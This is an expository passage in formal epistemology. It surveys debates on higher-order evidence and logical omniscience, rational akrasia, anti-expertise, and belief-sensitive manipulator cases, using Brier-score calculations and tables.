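In the 2023 blog post *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that an ideal agent becomes certain of a logical truth T by reasoning. On Schwarz's view, the agent is certain of every logical truth simply because she is coherent, so news that she is bad at proofs gives her no reason to doubt T.

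She can even test her reasoning by working through a series of proofs and checking the conclusions against truths she already knows. If they match, she has evidence that she is good at proofs. A human who treated each conclusion as correct because she had proved it would be arguing in a circle, as the pilot would be if she inferred from her own twenty calculations that altitude hadn't affected her.

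Schwarz adds a puzzle like the one about the pilot's gauge readings. Any evidence entails a logical truth such as T, so how could evidence give an agent who sees this entailment a reason to doubt T?

His reply works for an agent defined only by her credences, but less clearly for one whose credences depend on a brain or circuit that somebody could tamper with. Even if she doesn't reason her way to T, something makes her certain of it, and she might learn that a drug makes people equally certain of falsehoods. Christensen could then restate Integration as a requirement about whatever produces her certainty. Schwarz's puzzle would remain, because her evidence would still entail T.

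### Giving up the ideal of logic

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper resolves the conflict by denying that ideal rationality requires certainty about all logical truths ("logical omniscience"). If a brilliant logician learns that somebody drugged her before she wrote a proof, she should become less confident of its conclusion, even if she never makes mistakes.

Declan Smithies disagrees about such ideal agents and thinks the logician should doubt that she reasoned well but stay certain of the conclusion. Skipper objects that she would then have to think she had probably reached a true conclusion by luck, through a faulty proof. After a long series of such proofs, she would have to believe she had been incredibly lucky every time.

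Skipper also objects to Christensen's view that the ideals can conflict. One objection relies on the principles that rationality never requires anything logically impossible, and that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. Each of Christensen's ideals can be satisfied on its own, but the second principle combines them into a requirement that nobody could meet, which the first principle rules out. Christensen therefore has to reject one of the principles. He could reject the second, as some philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas do.

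The other objection is that Christensen's three ideals don't determine which of them the logician should violate, although it seems clear that she should give up her certainty about logic. If Christensen adds that she should, his view becomes hard to distinguish from Skipper's. Christensen can still say that something is lost when she gives up coherence, as when a person breaks a promise for a good reason. But this difference is modest, and Skipper could accept much of it by treating coherence as desirable but not required.

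Skipper suggests that logic may govern reasoning instead of states of belief. On this view, an ideal agent would never commit a fallacy but could still be unsure of a logical truth. In Titelbaum's example, an agent is more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is mortal. She seems to be at fault however she reached those beliefs, and Skipper's suggestion doesn't explain why.

### Believing what you think is irrational

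Titelbaum's argument fails if akrasia can be rational. Christensen agrees that akrasia is often irrational. In one example, Anya, a medical resident, has been awake for 30 hours and has a history of miscalculating doses when tired. If she stays confident of a dose while admitting that her confidence is probably irrational, she is making a serious mistake, because whatever makes her belief irrational also makes it likely to be false.

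In a different case, Chitra's philosophy professors have persuaded her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They admit that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but deny that such beliefs are rational. Chitra is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her earlier ones did, but thinks this confidence is irrational. The professors are wrong about rationality, but she has good reason to believe them because they are recognized experts. Still, it would be absurd for her to start worrying about the sandwich.

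Christensen's other example, Berto, believes he has taken a drug that makes people almost always misjudge whether certain arguments are valid, but the pill was a placebo. He looks at a valid argument and it seems valid to him. Because he expects to have misjudged it, he concludes that it is invalid. Christensen thinks this is the most rational conclusion for him to draw. Berto accepts a theory of rationality on which someone in his position should first assess an argument correctly and then reverse the verdict. Since he now thinks the argument is invalid, he thinks the rational response would have been to see that and then conclude that it is valid. He therefore considers his own belief irrational but probably true.

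Berto and Chitra both expect the rational belief to differ from the accurate one, so they have no reason to give up beliefs they consider irrational but accurate. Christensen allows that they may still be less than perfectly rational, since Berto is wrong about logic and Chitra is wrong about rationality. But he doesn't think their akrasia is a further fault. He compares it to an apology, which is appropriate only if you have done something wrong but is not itself wrong.

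Accepting this kind of akrasia doesn't resolve the conflict over T. The flawless agent doubts whether her thinking leads to true beliefs, so she is in Anya's position, not Chitra's.

### A manipulator who responds to your credence

The conflict over T depends on what you think of your own reasoning. In other cases, your belief affects whether the claim is true. Suppose a manipulator can read your credence in a claim p, and makes p true exactly when that credence is below 1/2. You know all this, and you always know your own credence.

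If your credence in p is below 1/2, you know that p is true and should raise your credence to 1. But your credence is then no longer below 1/2, so you know that p is false and should lower it to 0, which makes p true again, so no credence is stable. A completely vague credence doesn't help either, because it isn't below 1/2, so you would know that p is false.

| Your credence in p | Is p true? | Brier loss | Credence your evidence now supports |
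|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.49 | Yes | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

A credence of exactly 1/2 gives the smallest possible loss, 1/4. But with that credence, you are undecided about p even though you know it is false.

Berto can correct for a drug by reversing his first impression. This doesn't work against the manipulator, who responds to the credence the agent has after any correction.

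Earl Conee described a similar case in 1982, in which a device makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state if and only if their brains are not in that state. According to Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Conee thought you should suspend judgment about whether your brain is in the state. But if you know you have done so, you can infer that it is. Conee allows you not to draw this inference, even though you know both premises. Roy Sorensen objected in 1987 that this sets too low a standard for rationality, because the inference is so simple.

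### How wrong can you think you are?

An "anti-expert" on a subject is someone whose beliefs about it tend to be false. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that one of your faculties is a poor guide to the truth from learning that it tends to give false answers. They argue that these discoveries call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are.

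There are limits to how inaccurate you can expect your own credences to be. If you know that your credence in a claim is x, your expected Brier loss is x(1 − x), by the same calculation as for the traveler in Shangri-La, and this is never more than 1/4. If you have ten beliefs and at least 0.9 credence in each, the expected number of false ones is at most one, so your credence that five or more are false can be at most 1/5. You can't rationally stay this confident in your beliefs while thinking that most of them are false, although you can think that about someone else's confident beliefs.

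If you are coherent and know your own credences, similar reasoning limits how confident you can be that the manipulator works as described. If your credence in p is below 1/2, his working as described implies that p is true, so you can't be more confident that he works than you are in p. If your credence in p is at least 1/2, his working as described implies that p is false, so you can't be more confident that he works than you are in not-p. Either way, your credence that he works can't exceed 1/2, however often you have watched him succeed.

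Egan and Elga conclude that it is never rational to consider yourself an anti-expert. Sorensen likewise thinks that no empirical evidence could make it rational to believe that you are in a case like Conee's. This avoids the instability, but it seems dogmatic to reject a thousand successful trials just because you couldn't consistently accept what they show.

Raleigh argues that refusing to believe the evidence won't always work, because some cases don't depend on empirical evidence. One example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in your mind at the moment, including the thought itself. If you believe it, it is false, since you are in that state. Raleigh argues that you can discover by reflection alone that no stable attitude toward the thought is available.

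Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that real people can become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. This needn't conflict with the calculations above, which apply to agents who are coherent and know their own credences. Someone who is unsure how confident she is may do well to suspect that her firmest opinions about a subject are wrong.

The manipulator also has less power over someone with imperfect self-knowledge. Suppose you can't tell whether your credence in p is below 1/2, and you consider both possibilities equally likely. You should then think p 50% likely. If your credence is in fact 1/2, it is coherent and fits your evidence, and you have no reason to change it. Perfect self-knowledge, which sounds like part of ideal rationality, therefore makes the problem insoluble.

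### Should you break the laws of probability?

Michael Caie gives a more radical answer. In *Paradox and Belief* (2011), he examined what paradoxes such as the liar ("this sentence is false") imply about rational belief. In a 2013 article, he argued that someone who aims at accuracy should sometimes have incoherent credences. The reason becomes clear when we count the person's credence in not-p as well as their credence in p.

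| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Is p true? | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | No | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | No | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes | 1.125 |

The first row has the smallest loss possible, although its credences add up to 1.5. According to a standard argument for Probabilism, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. The third row would have a smaller loss than the first, whether p was true or false, if changing your credences didn't change p's truth value. But adopting its credences makes p true, which raises your loss from 0.25 to 1.125.

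Coherence doesn't keep you from losing money here either. With the credences in the first row, you would pay $1.50 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if p is true and one that pays $1 if p is false, and lose 50 cents. With the credences in the second row, you would consider 50 cents a fair price for the first ticket alone. If you bought it, you would lose the 50 cents, because your credence makes p false.

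A defender of Probabilism can reply that this argument, like Schwarz's epistemic bribe, involves rewarding a belief for its effects. If p is false, the accurate credence in p is 0, even though having that credence would make p true. The reply is reasonable, but you can't use it to decide what to believe, because a credence of 0 is no more stable than any other.

### Different ways to fall short

In Christensen's case, you can satisfy each ideal on its own but not all of them together. The manipulator makes even a single requirement impossible to meet, namely that you have the credence your evidence supports once you have it. Skipper argues from the principle that rationality never requires what is logically impossible. To answer Christensen, Skipper also needs the principle that separate requirements add up to a joint one. The first principle alone is enough to answer someone who claims that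 you must find a stable credence in p, since no such credence exists. If that principle is true, the requirement doesn't apply to you, and failing to meet it doesn't make you irrational.

An inaccurate belief is different, because you can be wrong without violating any requirement. Suppose the manipulator instead sets the chance of p at 1 minus your credence. If your credence is 1/2, the chance of p is also 1/2, so your credence is stable and fits your evidence perfectly. Your expected Brier loss is still 1/4, the same as the smallest loss in the original case, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a rational credence was available.

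Ruth can do much worse without being to blame. If she falsely remembers a negative test result, her credence that she is infected should be about 0.014. If she is in fact infected, her loss is about 0.97, but she has a stable credence to hold and no reason to doubt it.
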